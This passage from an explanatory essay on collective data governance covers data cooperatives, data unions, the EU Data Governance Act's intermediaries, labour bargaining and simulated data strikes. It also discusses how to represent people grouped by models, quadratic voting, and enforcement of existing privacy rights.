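Cooperatives produced more working examples. Driver's Seat, owned by gig workers, analysed data from people who drove for platforms such as Uber to help them work out when and where they would earn most. Salus Coop, founded in Barcelona in 2017, lets members share health data for non-commercial research while keeping control over its use. But cooperatives need income, and some compete with companies that pay workers less and use customers' data more freely. Mühlhoff warns that a community's cooperative could train models that people then use to discriminate against minorities.

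Data unions had achieved the least. The Dutch Datavakbond wanted to bargain with Facebook and Google over Europeans' data, but in 2023 it was still campaigning and giving privacy advice. No data union modelled on a labour union had by then been recognised as representing the people whose data it wanted to bargain over. Swash, a browser add-on run partly as a decentralised autonomous organisation, had the less ambitious aim of selling members' browsing data and sharing the money with them. Duncan doubts that most people would keep voting on how an organisation uses their data.

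Viljoen notes that most private trusts pool only the rights of people who supply data. Adam could join one and vote on what happens to his picture, but Ben could not, because he supplied no data.

### Intermediaries under EU law

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, gives some of these organisations a legal framework. A *data intermediation service* connects people or companies that hold data with those who want to use it, and can help people negotiate terms together. According to the European Commission, the service must be legally separate from the provider's other services and may use the data it acquires only to improve the intermediation service.

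Few companies have registered as data intermediaries. SealMetrics' *Data Intermediation Services*, a software vendor's guide, reports 27 registered providers, compared with an expected 100 to 150, and attributes the shortfall to the burden of registration. Weak demand could matter as much, since a provider that cannot exploit the data has to find customers willing to pay for the service. In *Data Governance Act*, the Dutch regulator ACM announced the country's first registration and called on other companies to follow.

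The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* says that the Digital Omnibus, which also contains the clause on AI training, would move these rules into the Data Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing says that registration would become voluntary and give providers the right to use an official EU label. EDRi (2026) argues that the lighter rules for intermediaries are part of a wider shift of power towards companies that hold data. The rules could still change, because the Parliament's draft report from June also contains new ones on intermediation (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

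### Bargaining and data strikes

Trade unions often have power that data unions lack, because labour law in many countries requires employers to negotiate with them. This power does not guarantee a good result. Couriers for the delivery app Foodora won the right to unionise in Canada in 2020, but the company then left the country. Under pressure from the union, it paid about 3.5 million dollars to those who lost work, according to Duncan.

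Bargaining over training data has become more urgent as companies record people at work. In *Robotics Is Coming for Workers' Data. It's Time for a National Response*, McCullough, Newman and Nguyen (2026) describe how the robotics industry collects this data and argue for stronger labour laws and more power for workers. A photograph with their article shows factory workers in Tamil Nadu, India, filming their own movements with head-mounted cameras.

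Hollywood's screenwriters had already tried to bargain over AI training. In 2023, after a 148-day strike, the Writers Guild of America won limits on how studios could use AI to write scripts. The contract did not settle whether companies could train models on members' existing scripts, and only reserved the Guild's right to argue that doing so was unlawful or broke the agreement.

The people who sort, label and check data for AI are organising too. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that a new initiative, Data Workers United, aims to connect them across countries and support them in labour disputes. Unlike a data union, it represents people paid to prepare data rather than everyone the data describe.

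A workplace union can often bind all the workers it represents to a deal, including those who voted against it, but it cannot represent people elsewhere who may lose their jobs to a robot trained on recordings of those workers.

People who have no employer to bargain with can instead withhold their data in a *data strike*. In 2019 Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated data strikes against film recommendation systems. They removed some users' ratings, measured how much worse the recommendations became, and concluded that strikes could give users real leverage. In 2021 Vincent and Hecht simulated users who gave their data to a competitor. In some cases, data from 20% of users brought a small rival 80% of the way to the original company's best performance.

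These simulations assumed that people would take part, but in a real strike each person decides alone and nobody is bound, so everyone can wait for others to act. A language model that learned from public text is also harder to strike against than a recommendation system, because strikers cannot withdraw what it has already learned. The effect of a strike also depends on who withdraws, as it did with the households that have gardens and in the deletion experiments on image classifiers.

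### Who speaks for a statistical pattern?

People whom a model groups together usually do not know that they belong to a group, unlike union members or residents of a town. The applicant the bank refused was scored alongside others who had missed one payment, lived at their address for two years and applied for two loans. They have never met, and any of them would leave the group by moving house. They cannot elect a representative or even find one another.

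Mühlhoff's proposal needs no members because it gives rights to society in general and to groups that suffer discrimination, which supervisory bodies and class actions would enforce. This works best when a pattern matches a trait that the law already recognises. The applicants in the Workday case could sue together because they were all over 40, but no organisation has a reason to watch over people who have lived at their address for two years.

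Viljoen wants institutions that represent whole populations, and says her approach raises the question of how to identify the right "public". A town is the obvious public for its own water data, but no equivalent body has the authority to make decisions about a chatbot trained on posts from dozens of countries.

### Majorities and the right to refuse

Collective control of data is hard to reconcile with voluntary membership. An organisation that people are free to leave cannot control what companies learn about its members from everyone else's data. An authority could control the data of a whole population, but only if it did not let everyone leave. Under a compulsory water-monitoring scheme, a resident could argue and vote against the plan, lose, and still have her water use recorded.

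Voting rules can give more weight to a minority that cares strongly. Some DAOs use *quadratic voting*, in which people have a limited number of credits and casting *n* votes costs *n*² credits. If 70 households mildly support a plan and spend one credit each, they cast 70 votes. If 30 households strongly oppose it and spend nine credits each, they cast 90 votes, and the plan fails. But the rule measures only how strongly people feel, so the households with gardens could use it to block a fair plan as easily as poor households could use it to block an unfair one.

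Viljoen replies that Cate gives up very little, because her refusal never stopped Waterorg from learning about households like hers. Governments already require some data from everyone, for example to collect taxes. Viljoen would still keep some rights for individuals, including rights over biometric identifiers and the right not to be singled out or re-identified from data meant to describe a population. She thinks the GDPR's individual rights could be a useful backstop for public data projects, but warns that strong individual rights could block those projects.

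This would probably protect a woman whose phone number a model had memorised. It does less for the father who wrote about his child's death, because he objects to the use itself. If a democratic body approved that use, he could lose the chance Article 21 now gives him to refuse it. The case for overriding him is also much weaker than in Cate's town, because excluding his posts would not cause a water shortage.

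### Enforcing the rights that exist

Another response is that existing rights have hardly been tested properly, and that faster, better-funded regulators would achieve more than new organisations. Max Schrems, for example, is still waiting for a decision about his date of birth. Regulators can also protect people who have never joined any organisation, as the Irish Data Protection Commission did when it dealt with AI agents that collect private messages. No trust or cooperative in Duncan's survey had achieved anything on that scale.

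This argument is convincing for harms that the law already forbids. But enforcing existing law would not help Ben, because every company in the second version of his story may have obeyed it. Enforcement also does not settle whether a town should record everyone's water use. Those cases need new rules, but not necessarily new institutions. Germany banned credit scores based on addresses alone through ordinary legislation, and the ban protects people who do not know which group a model has put them in.
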